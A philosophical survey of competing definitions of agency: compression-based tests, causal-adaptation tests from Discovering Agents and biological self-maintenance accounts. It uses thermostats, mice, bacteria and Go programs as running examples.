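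Suppose we suspect that an animal is trying to get food. We begin with a generalisation about its goal, which, following Bennett's *Cognitive ethology*, is roughly that the animal does whatever would bring it food, if it physically can. For example, it kills or climbs whenever doing so would bring it food.

We then check whether a simple link between stimulus and movement explains the same cases. Bennett imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This may feed it very well, but the rule about the chemical explains everything it does, so beliefs and desires add nothing to the explanation.

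Now suppose that the animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different signs. The situations in which it acts have in common only that it can do something to get food, and its movements have in common only that they get it food. If we leave food out of the description, we are left with an unrelated collection of sights, smells and movements, so we have good reason to explain what the animal does by its desire for food and its beliefs about how to get it.

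The last step allows for mistakes, since a real animal sometimes goes after things that aren't food. Bennett therefore requires only that each situation resemble, as far as the animal can perceive, situations in which it could get food, and that the animal move in a way that would probably have worked in those situations.

The thermostat fails at the second step. Bennett points out in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that a single mechanism accounts for everything it does. The switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens when it rises to 70, and we can explain this without saying that the thermostat has a goal of 68 degrees. The same rule can describe devices with quite different sensors without mentioning beliefs, which weakens McCarthy's argument from the variety of thermostats. *E. coli* probably fails too, because its swimming toward food depends on one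 chain of reactions from receptors to motors. In this it looks much like the animal with tentacles. A hare passes because it escapes foxes in many different ways.

Bennett says that the condition doesn't depend on whether something is an animal or an artifact, and that it can be met to different degrees. It is hard to decide, though, what counts as a single mechanism. A Go program has only one mechanism in the sense that one network chooses all its moves, but no short rule connects the positions to the moves unless it mentions winning. To apply the condition here, we need some way to measure how simple a description is.

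### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices*, by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, turns the comparison into a calculation. A "device" is a rule that uses the system's past inputs and outputs to give the probability of each possible next output. An "agent" is a system that has a goal and usually chooses the action that best achieves it.

An observer doesn't know which device or which agent might be producing the behaviour. The paper therefore combines all the candidate devices into one mixture, a weighted average of the probabilities they give to the observed outputs. It does the same for all the candidate agents. Before any observation, the two mixtures are equally likely to be right. If *D* is the probability that the device mixture gave to the behaviour and *A* is the probability that the agent mixture gave to it, Bayes' rule says:

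P(agent, given the behaviour) = ½*A* / (½*A* + ½*D*) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid maze with four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move. Six things can be in front of it and it has four possible moves, which makes 24 contexts and more than 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. The mixture also includes devices that behave erratically. An agent's goal is to reach one particular balloon. The observer uses the complete map to work out the best moves toward each balloon in advance.

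Each result below is a negative log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gave to the triangle's moves, with the sign reversed. A lower number means a better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | almost 0 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
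| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps (the shortest route took 36) | 83.53 | 72.04 | almost 1 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | almost 0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the two scores differ by 144.11 − 141.64 = 2.47, so the moves are e^2.47 ≈ 11.8 times as probable under the device mixture as under the agent mixture. The probability that the triangle is a device is therefore 11.8 / (11.8 + 1), or 0.92.

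That figure is less informative than it looks. An observer who gave each of the four moves a probability of one quarter at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.63, which is better than either mixture. Both explanations are therefore poor, and the device explanation is only slightly better than the other. The calculation still gives one of them a high probability because it is based on the assumption that one of the two mixtures must be right.

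The results also depend on which goals the observer allows. The calculation never tested whether the triangle following the walls wants to avoid them, because the only goals in the experiment were the balloons. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. When agents had to keep a single goal, the device mixture scored 64.49 and the agent mixture 92.14, which strongly favours a device because lower scores are better. When agents could occasionally change goals, the agent score fell to 30.30, which favours an agent.

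### The knife edge

In the general version of the theory, each extra bit in a description's length halves its weight. This explains why *Agents and Devices* places the thermostat on a "knife edge". Describing it as a device is about as simple as describing it as an agent, and both descriptions predict the same switching in ordinary use, so watching it for longer doesn't help decide between them. If one description were a single bit shorter, it would be twice as probable as the other, and a difference that small could come from the choice of language for writing the descriptions.

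AlphaGo's policy network reacts to each position without searching ahead, so it is as much a stimulus-response system as the thermostat. But stating its goal takes much less space than listing its weights, which puts it at the other extreme from the thermostat. On this theory, a purely reactive system can therefore be an agent.

A goal is a short description of a system's behavior only for an observer who can already work out how to achieve it. Someone who can't find good moves in a game can't use "it wants to win" to predict a player's next move. One could add a program that finds good moves and call the result a description of a device. This description would be longer than the description of an agent only by the length of the program, however long the system went on playing.

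The paper acknowledges this problem and considers penalizing devices for computing time as well as length. But agents' planning would still go unpenalized, and then everything might look like an agent. It therefore suggests giving agents less weight, for example by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, but gives no reason for exactly doubling it. This choice probably makes little difference for AlphaGo, but it could decide whether a thermostat counts as an agent. The paper accepts that the result is relative to an observer and calls the probability subjective.

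### Tiny choices and lucky rocks

*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, raises two objections. One is that the method cannot work when a system has very few possible behaviours. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and can go either way. There are only four fixed rules it could follow, and two bits are enough to name any of them, so "it wants the cheese" cannot be a much shorter description, even if it is true.

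The other objection is that the method uses only a system's actual behavior, so it may count accidental success as agency. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it isn't trying to. The rock is a slightly unfair example, because the theory also allows a system to be described as a device, and "it stays where it is" describes the rock very simply, but the objection is sound. In the maze experiments, the experimenter could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves. A triangle that replayed a recorded route to the magenta balloon would get exactly the same score as one that planned the route itself.

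The later paper *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) deals with the first objection by measuring predictive accuracy instead of comparing the lengths of descriptions. Its method takes a candidate goal and, for each level of success at it, finds the most random behaviour that would reach that level. These behaviours serve as models of the system, and the measure is how much better the best one predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does.

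The measure works even for a single choice between two options. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to what the mouse does is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for such a choice.

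The measure also gives thermostats a high score. If we replace the position of the cheese with a cold or warm room, the mouse's movement with switching the heater on or off, and getting the cheese with a comfortable room, the calculation is the same. A reliable thermostat therefore scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. A thermostat wired backwards also scores 0.69, because the measure scores consistently defeating a goal as highly as achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems a negative score instead.

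The measure only partly answers the objection about accidents. In one experiment, the researchers calculated the best behaviour for reaching a target in a windy grid world and then made the target larger. The score was 37.8 for a target one square long and between 16.8 and 21.4 for targets of two to four squares. More behaviours succeed when the target is easy to reach, so success is weaker evidence that a system was aiming at it. A rock that can only sit still scores zero, because there is nothing to predict. But if we treat its size as a choice among many sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, it gets the highest possible score.

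MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions can count as its goal, so measuring a language model against the text it produces would not be very informative. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a related problem. We can usually assume that animals have drives such as feeding and fleeing, and infer their beliefs from what they do. But we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, and many combinations of the two may fit the same behaviour.

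Other researchers have replaced the test of which stance predicts better. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), the test is whether one can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs about a task, and its actions as the best ones given those beliefs. This avoids the problem of compression, but *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) points out that a system generally has many such interpretations. It questions whether this test can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

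*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a system's internals as well as its behaviour, because an agent that keeps failing may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it. Examining internals might also distinguish the triangle that plans its route from the one that replays it. Without doing so, we can predict both equally well by supposing that they want the magenta balloon, as long as the balloon doesn't move.

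## The view that agents would act differently if their actions had different effects

Moving the balloon is one way to distinguish a triangle that plans its route there from one that replays a recorded route, because only the planner will change course. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, bases its definition of an agent on experiments of this kind. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

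The definition builds on Dennett's idea that an agent acts for reasons. For example, a firm that sets its price to make a profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Finding out whether something is an agent therefore requires changing the effects of its actions, or working out what it would do if they changed, rather than only watching what it does.

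### Values and mechanisms

Kenton and his co-authors state the definition in terms of causal models. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that gives its value (or the probability of each value) from the variables that directly affect it. To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding its usual rule. Interventions reveal causes that observation alone can miss. For example, heaters run most in cold weather, so someone who only watched them might conclude that they cause the cold. Switching a few on by hand would show that they don't.

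Switching a heater on by hand changes a variable, while replacing the heater with a cooler changes a mechanism, the rule that connects the switch to the room's temperature. The models in *Discovering Agents* have a separate variable for each mechanism, so one can ask whether changing one mechanism changes another. In most physical systems it doesn't. For example, air gets colder with altitude in the same way whether a country is flat or mountainous. Agents are an exception, because an agent's policy, the mechanism behind its choices, responds to the mechanisms that determine the effects of those choices.

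### The mouse on the ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese either by arriving on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there:

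P(cheese, heading right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse heads left, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. The cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and no cheese is worth 0, so these probabilities are also its expected payoffs. The table shows how the payoffs change when someone alters the ice, the cheese or both.

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Payoff for heading right | Payoff for heading left |
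|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

When the cheese moves mostly to the left, the payoffs swap. If the mouse learns of this and starts heading left, the switch is evidence that it is an agent. It should also switch if the ice gets so slippery that it usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. If both change at once, heading right is best again, so a mouse that reversed its habit at any change would wrongly head left. In the last row, the cheese is less predictable but heading right still pays more, so a mouse that keeps heading right gives no evidence either way. Unlike a comparison of description lengths, the test works even though the mouse has only two options.

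Changing its behaviour is not enough to make something an agent. Iron rusts faster in damper air, but it would do so whatever the rust led to. The paper's procedure therefore includes a check where the experimenter stops the mouse's choice from having any effect. If moving the cheese still changes which way the mouse heads, the mouse was not changing direction in order to get the cheese. Another check separates ends from means by testing whether the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. If so, it should stop responding to changes in the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

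In some situations, no such experiment can succeed. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They use the example to criticise MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, but it is also a problem for this view, because changing the ice would not make either direction better. They also ask whether a mouse that goes to the cheese wants that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. Interventions help with this question, because one can swap the cheese for another piece or for bread, but each distinction needs its own experiment.

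### The thermostat with and without its creation process

The rock that blocks a pipe fails the test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

The thermostat fails too, even though it responds to its surroundings. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. When the room gets cold, the strip bends, the contacts close and the cooler starts. This makes the room even colder, which keeps the contacts closed. The thermostat can compensate for an open window because turning on the heater still warms the room. With the cooler, switching on has the opposite effect, and nothing in the thermostat can correct for that. So a system can satisfy the inclusive definition, which requires only feedback toward a goal, and fail this one.

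But the thermostat together with its creation process passes the test, because designers who knew about the cooler would probably have made the contacts close when the room was warm. *Discovering Agents* applies the same reasoning to most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Suppose the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won. A frozen Go program would keep surrounding territory and lose, while a program trained under the new rules would learn to give territory away. So the training process, rather than the frozen program, counts as an agent.

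A single bacterium seems to fail this test. If a sugar became poisonous, the cell's receptors would still respond to it as before, and the cell would probably swim toward it and die. Over many generations, cells that avoided the sugar would replace the others. So the bacterium, like the thermostat, passes only when considered together with the process that produced it. A hare can pass alone, because it can learn within its lifetime that a familiar escape route no longer works.

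### An insight or a relocation?

Kenton and his co-authors consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. One of them, Tom Everitt, went further in the comments on the forum post *Discovering Agents*, writing that the thermostat "inherits its agency from the humans that designed it". He made a similar point about a spinal reflex, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different world.

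This may only move the agency from the thermostat to its designers. A doorstop adapts to nothing, but its makers would have shaped it differently if floors were more slippery, so the doorstop together with its creation process also passes. So does the rock, if a plumber chose it to fit the pipe. Almost anything people make for a purpose passes, whether or not it senses or does anything. The thermostat therefore contributes nothing to the result, and the designers do all the adapting.

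This criticism is weaker when applied to a training process. If the rules of Go change, training can produce a different policy even if the program's designers do not notice the change or know which moves are good. The adaptation happens during training, so people who look only at the finished policy may miss it.

*Discovering Agents* gives the example of a recommender system. Some researchers had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks that a model of its user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers usually build these models from data about past users. If people began to react differently to what the system showed them, the model would predict different clicks and training would produce a different policy. The system would then be adapting to the way it influences people, which suggests that the influence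 is more than a side effect. An analysis can show this only if it includes the process that produces the model and the policy.

So the extended test finds something real, but "the thermostat with its creation process" is an odd name for it. A reader commenting on *Discovering Agents* pointed out that most people think of agents as physical systems, and that it is counterintuitive to count a system and its creation process together as an agent. The engineers may have died decades before anyone installs the thermostat. It seems clearer to say that the engineers were agents and made a thermostat. Everitt himself suggested a separate notion of "proper agents", which adapt by themselves and do not merely inherit their agency. He thought humans would qualify but an ant probably would not quite.

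### What it means to be aware of a change

A mouse can adapt only to changes it is in some sense aware of. To keep the mind out of the definition, Kenton and his co-authors imagine putting the mouse on the ice again and again, letting it learn from earlier rounds, and recording what it does once its behaviour has settled. The mouse can adapt to a change of mechanism, which lasts through all the rounds, but not to a change of value, which happens in a single round after its behaviour has settled. An exact measurement would take infinitely many rounds. With people, one can shorten the process by telling them what has changed.

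Passing the test is more informative than failing it, because a failure can have more than one explanation. A mouse that keeps heading right may not want cheese, or it may not have noticed that the cheese has moved. The proof that the procedure finds the right agents assumes that each agent can respond to the changes and always does what best serves its goals. People often don't meet the second assumption, as when a smoker learns that cigarettes are harmful and keeps smoking. The paper says only that humans would usually adapt.

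It is also unclear how long to wait for the behavior to change. A mouse may need a few dozen rounds to adapt, a Go program needs retraining, and bacteria may need thousands of generations. In each case a long series of outcomes produces a new policy. We count the mouse by itself as an agent because we treat learning as something it does, whereas we treat training and evolution as things that happen to the program and the bacteria.

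*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) models such a process step by step. In one example, a program repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward. After each choice, it revises its policy using only its previous policy, the choice it made and the reward it got. It never observes the rule that generates the rewards. A direct link from that rule to the policy appears only in a second, summary model, which describes the system after learning has settled. Adaptation in the sense of the definition is therefore a property of the whole process rather than of any single step.

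### The choice of variables

Someone also has to decide which variables are mechanisms. Ryan Carey, commenting on the forum post *Discovering Agents*, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original definition, make a related criticism using the mouse example. A modeller can describe the same mouse, ice and cheese with or without separate variables for the mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only in the description that includes them.

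Everitt replied to Carey that a repeated game gives a natural division between ordinary variables, which are what happens within a round, and mechanisms, which are the rules that govern the rounds. This works well for the mouse but less well for some frozen policies. Suppose a program was trained with the cheese always on the left but learned to head for any cheese it sees. If the cheese moves to the right, the program heads right. It fails the test if its policy is the rule that connects what it sees to what it does, because that rule hasn't changed, but it passes if its policy is just the direction it takes, because that has adapted.

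The same problem arises for the mouse, which may learn from experience by a single rule that stays the same all its life. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* cites a general result of this kind, that any policy counts as adaptive or fixed depending on which changes in behaviour one chooses to count.

The procedure's result depends on which variables the modeller includes. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* shows this with a model whose variables are a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it and whether the thermometer's reading is correct. With all three included, the procedure classes the blueprint as a decision and the correct reading as its goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision, since a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. A device that only measures temperature then takes the designer's role,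 because nothing else in the model represents the designer. If the modeller instead leaves out whether the reading is correct, the thermometer becomes the goal.

*Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) states that the procedure finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". Kenton expects that choosing coarser variables can change how many agents the procedure finds but usually not whether it finds any, though he says he has no results on this. In one of the full paper's examples, a program has one part that acts and another that rates the actions. A detailed model of the program contains two agents, while a coarser model contains one.

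*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) regards this as a weakness of any approach that models agents from outside, because the verdict may vary with the observer. It also argues that needing an outside agent to draw the line between a system and its surroundings leads to an infinite regress. But once two observers agree on the variables, they can't choose whether the mouse switches. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) proposes a related method, in which an observer specifies which part of the world is the system, then uses randomised interventions to measure how the system and its surroundings affect each other. On its account, agency requires more than interaction and also depends on features such as how selective and persistent the effects are.

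### What a system must know in order to adapt

The definition concerns what a system would do and leaves open how it does it. Some later work examines what a system needs internally to adapt. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently large set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The better the agent performs, the more accurate the model must be, and the model is exact if the agent always does the best possible thing. Their proof reconstructs the model from the agent's policies. The mouse needs to know very little to keep heading right until the cheese moves, but to choose correctly in every row of its table, it needs information about how the ice and the cheese together determine its chances.

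*General agents contain world models* (2025) finds that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than carrying out many different tasks in one unchanging environment. A program could therefore be very versatile and still fail the adaptation test.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition from *Discovering Agents* and turns it into three conditions for "functional agency". One is that the system can represent how actions relate to outcomes. The thermostat clearly fails this condition. Even McCarthy, who credited it with believing that the room is too cold, did not credit it with any belief about what the heater does. Its designers do have such beliefs, which is another reason to locate the agency in them. The condition also narrows the definition. Bacteria, taken together with the evolution that created them, pass the original test because evolution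 changes what they do when their surroundings change. As far as anyone knows, though, evolution does this without representing anything, so they would fail the new condition.

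## The view that agents must maintain themselves

An individual bacterium keeps swimming toward a sugar that has become poisonous, so it fails the adaptation test. Other philosophers and biologists would say the test is at fault, because they regard the bacterium as the simplest clear case of an agent: it must keep acting in order to exist. On their view, an agent must maintain itself by continually producing and repairing its own parts and boundary. Bacteria, plants and hares do this, but thermostats, Go programs and language models do not. The view therefore agrees with the common opinion that organisms are agents and present machines are not, and gives a reason for it.

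### Things that make themselves

Immanuel Kant set out the basic idea in 1790, when he called organisms "natural purposes". One wheel of a watch moves another but does not produce it, and a broken watch does not repair itself. A tree's leaves feed the wood that bears them and would die without it, so each part exists by means of the others. Kant thought we must judge organisms as if they had purposes but cannot know that they do. His successors in biology drop this reservation. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, they also depart from him by putting self-organisation rather than design at the centre of the idea.

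*Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, quotes a 1968 essay in which the philosopher Hans Jonas asked what makes an organism one thing. An artifact is one thing because people treat it as one, but an organism's identity, Jonas wrote, is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". A stone remains the same stone without doing anything, while an organism must keep replacing its own matter to continue existing. Jonas concluded that "to be" is the intrinsic goal of metabolism.

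In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this kind of self-production "autopoiesis". A cell is the standard example, as Jaeger explains in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). Its metabolism makes proteins, nucleic acids and lipids, which fold and assemble properly only in a fluid of the right composition. The cell maintains this composition by moving nutrients, salts and waste across its membrane, which consists of lipids and proteins the cell has made.

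### Three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues turn this tradition into a definition with three conditions. The first is individuality, which means that the system must mark itself off from its surroundings without anyone else doing it. They argue that if an observer had to draw an agent's boundary, someone else would have to draw the observer's, and so on without end. We can call a desk, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but only our convenience makes them one system. A clock's parts hold together, but what belongs to the clock still depends on what people use it for. To meet the condition, a system must be a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down on its own.

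The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be the source of what it does. This is hard to define. Requiring an agent to supply the energy for its actions would exclude a gliding bird, which controls its flight with tiny movements but gets most of its energy from the wind. The 1943 essay on purpose used this criterion and so had to class a soaring bird as passive. It is also hard to rely on statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move through the air in much the same way and differ only for a split second at the start.

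Barandiaran and his co-authors use three equations to describe the moment a cliff diver jumps. The first describes how the system's state changes, given its current state and that of its environment. The second does the same for the environment, so these two equations treat the system and environment alike. Both hold only under certain background conditions, such as whether there is ground underfoot. The third equation describes how the system's own state changes some of those conditions during a limited period. A few muscle movements take the diver from solid rock into free fall, and gravity then causes nearly all of the motion. The diver is still the source of the dive, because the diver changed the conditions under which gravity acts. The same movements a few metres back from the edge would have produced a harmless jump, so the action also depends on the setting.

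The equations do not exclude someone who stumbles over the edge, since that person's own leg movements also lead from rock to air. The paper concedes that asymmetry does not capture whether an action is aimed at an outcome, so it adds a third condition, normativity. An agent regulates its interactions by norms, or goals, that come from the agent itself and that it can fail to meet. A bacterium can fail to find food, for example, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. For living things, the basic norm comes from their need to persist, since some conditions allow a cell to continue and others destroy it, whatever anyone else wants.

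The paper applies the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Makes its own boundary? | Source of the interaction? | Interaction meets its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell in passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
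| Bacterium swimming by metabolism-dependent chemotaxis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A gas in a container has no boundary of its own. A cell does, and osmosis may bring its sugar concentration to a healthy level, but this happens through ordinary physics rather than the cell's organisation. By contrast, the cell's organisation is responsible when it pumps ions across its membrane against their natural direction of flow. When a person has a tremor, their body produces it, but the tremor does not respond to any of the person's norms. A kitten needs warmth, but its mother provides it.

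These verdicts apply only to particular interactions, because under the formal definition a system is an agent *for a particular coupling* with its environment. The kitten is not an agent when it is being warmed, but it may be one a minute later when it crawls toward its mother. Davidson's criterion for people is similar, since a person can be the agent of one event and not of another.

The bacterium's row in the table refers to a cell whose swimming depends on how well its metabolism is running. But the receptor pathway in *E. coli* responds to certain chemicals whether or not they are doing the cell any good. According to a footnote in the paper, a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, acts on the system like an external constraint. Taken strictly, this would make much of *E. coli*'s swimming something that happens to the cell rather than something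 it does. The species also senses changes in its own energy supply, so it probably still qualifies as an agent, but less easily than the table suggests.

### A thermostat that needs the heat

The table does not include a thermostat, which fails the first condition. Its metal strip does not need the magnet or the contacts to last, and would last at least as well if it were never used. The thermostat does better on the second condition. By closing its contacts it connects the heater, which changes how the room's temperature will develop, much as the diver's jump changes what gravity will do. It fails the third because the target of twenty degrees was set to suit people, and a cold room is bad for them but makes no difference to the thermostat.

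Suppose that damp corrodes the thermostat's contacts and the heater keeps them dry. The switching then helps to preserve the thermostat, and a long period without heat would be bad for it whatever its owner wanted. This looks like the beginning of a norm of the thermostat's own. The thermostat is still not an individual in the required sense, because the heat protects its factory-made contacts but cannot replace them. The definition requires a whole network of such dependencies. It is hard to say how complete the network must be, since organisms also rely on things they can't produce, as humans do with vitamin C.

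### Flames and storms

Some lifeless things seem to meet the self-maintenance requirement that thermostats fail. A candle flame melts and vaporises wax, which fuels the burning, and the hot air rising from the flame draws in fresh oxygen. Each of these processes depends on another and enables another, and each would stop without the others. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, raises the same kind of objection using autocatalysis, in which the products of a chemical reaction speed up that reaction. He argues that lifeless processes like this have the defining features of autopoiesis but no purpose.

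The second half of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition requires a system to change its interaction with the environment in a way that helps to keep it going. A bacterium does this when it tumbles sooner in worsening conditions and sets off in another direction, whereas a flame that is short of air just shrinks.

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman held that an agent is something that can act for its own sake, and he tied this ability to the way cells do physical work. Energy does useful work only when something channels it, as a cylinder makes hot gas push a piston instead of spreading in all directions. The cylinder is a constraint, which is something that shapes a process without being used up while the process runs. An engine's cylinder has to be made in a factory, but a cell builds new constraints itself, using the work it does under its present ones. Its enzymes channel reactions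 that supply material for new enzymes and membrane as the old ones wear out.

The philosophers of biology Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio call this mutual dependence "closure of constraints". For them, a system acts when its own organisation makes possible an interaction with the environment that helps to maintain that organisation. In Quanta Magazine, Moreno stresses that organisms change their surroundings as well as respond to them, if only by moving somewhere else.

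A flame lacks this closure because it uses up the wick and wax that guide its burning and does not make them. A hurricane is a harder case, since the storm itself forms the eye wall that channels its winds. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider closure outside biology highly unlikely, but they say it remains controversial whether self-organising physical systems have some simpler form of self-determination. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, also require a self-maintaining system to be differentiated, which broadly means that distinct parts contribute to its upkeep in distinct ways. A hurricane's eye and eye wall arguably meet that requirement. The safest ground for excluding the hurricane is again regulation, because a storm heading for cold water that will end it cannot detect the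 danger and turn away.

### Acting against one's own survival

If an agent's norms come from its need to persist, it is puzzling that organisms often act in ways that shorten their lives. A honeybee can die from stinging. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne give a more extreme example in *Biological agency* (2025), a critique in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*. Males of the small marsupial genus *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they suffer anaemia, liver damage and internal bleeding, and they die soon after the breeding season. Males live longer when researchers keep them from mating. A male looking for a mate is clearly acting, even though what he does doesn't help maintain him.

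Jaeger replies in a footnote that most organisms that sacrifice themselves do so for the benefit of offspring, relatives or other members of their species. He regards human suicide as a curious exception, which takes considerable effort against the instinct to survive. The reply explains how such behaviour could evolve, but it changes the account, because the norm for the male *Antechinus* would then come from what helped his ancestors to leave descendants, not from what he needs to persist. Suicide is also a serious exception for a theory of agency, since it is as clear a case of action as any. Treating the larger unit as the real agent may work for a bee, whose sting helps to maintain the hive, but the male *Antechinus* belongs to no comparable unit.

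Barandiaran and his co-authors can more easily account for agents that act against their own survival, because they allow norms to come from other self-sustaining forms of life, including psychological and cultural ones. For example, a hunger striker might starve the body to remain true to a political commitment. This explanation is plausible for people but much less plausible for marsupials.

A simpler solution would be to require that the agent maintain itself, but not that each of its actions contribute to this. The male then counts as an agent because his body continually rebuilds itself, whatever he is doing. But the body of the person with Parkinson's disease does too, and the tremor failed to count as an action only because it served none of the person's norms. So self-maintenance may well explain what kind of system can act, but the account needs another source of norms to distinguish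 such a system's actions from its other movements.

### Does an agent have to be alive?

Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that an agent need not be alive, although they think that life which must regulate its interactions is sufficient for agency. The processes that sustain one another could be patterns of brain activity or social habits instead of chemical reactions. For example, a nightly walk can become self-sustaining when each walk makes the next one more likely. Their definition therefore excludes the machines people have built so far, but it does not rule out that future machines could be agents.

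Jaeger's conclusion is much firmer. He argues that the first goal of any organism is to go on manufacturing itself, and that nobody gave it this goal. To stay alive, it must also behave in ways that suit its surroundings, which requires some internal model of its actions' consequences, though in a bacterium this can be a simple evolved mechanism. Algorithms can have models and a degree of autonomy, but a programmer or data scientist supplies their instructions, objectives, data and computing environment. He concludes that an algorithm always acts on behalf of someone else. Jaeger says the same about language models, whose task of completing text is very broad but still came from outside. He calls the whole field "algorithmic mimicry", recommends dropping the term "AI agent", and expects that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

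This argument relies on two claims about programs, that their goals come from outside and that nothing is at stake for them. Something can fit the first description without fitting the second. A sheepdog gets the goal of penning sheep from a shepherd, yet it is an agent when it pens them. Jaeger could answer that the shepherd builds on wants the dog already had, such as food and company, and that a program has none. But that answer depends mostly on the second claim. A Go program that no longer learns is no worse off when it loses than when it wins. A language model with tools might restart a failing server that it runs on, which at least resembles looking after itself, but people and other machines still make the server and supply its power.

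Jaeger's claims about agency are also separate from his claims about ability. In 2023 he thought that algorithms could not deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems. Language models now do so routinely, but their success does not refute his view of agency, because a program can be extremely capable without making any of its own parts.

Some structures inside a computer may be able to maintain themselves. In a cellular automaton, simple rules update each cell of a grid according to the cells near it, and patterns form that nobody designed. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025) searches for agents among such patterns. It defines self-maintenance as a structure's ability to change its interactions with its surroundings to keep its integrity. A pattern that did this could satisfy something close to the conditions in Barandiaran and colleagues'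 2009 definition, even though the program that runs the grid is an ordinary algorithm. Jaeger could object that the pattern manufactures nothing, since the computer goes on updating the grid whether or not the pattern survives. This is a good objection if self-maintenance has to be physical, but the 2009 definition does not require that.

### Does the word add anything?

DiFrisco and Gawne make the more basic charge that biological agency is "a concept without a research program". They mainly criticise the claim that organisms pursue goals in a way that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They point out that if we say a wound heals because the organism pursues the goal of healing, we still cannot predict when healing will fail. Biologists make progress on that question by studying the chemical signals that control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new tissue. DiFrisco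 and Gawne also doubt that anyone can test whether an organism as a whole causes its behaviour, because no one can disturb the whole without disturbing its parts.

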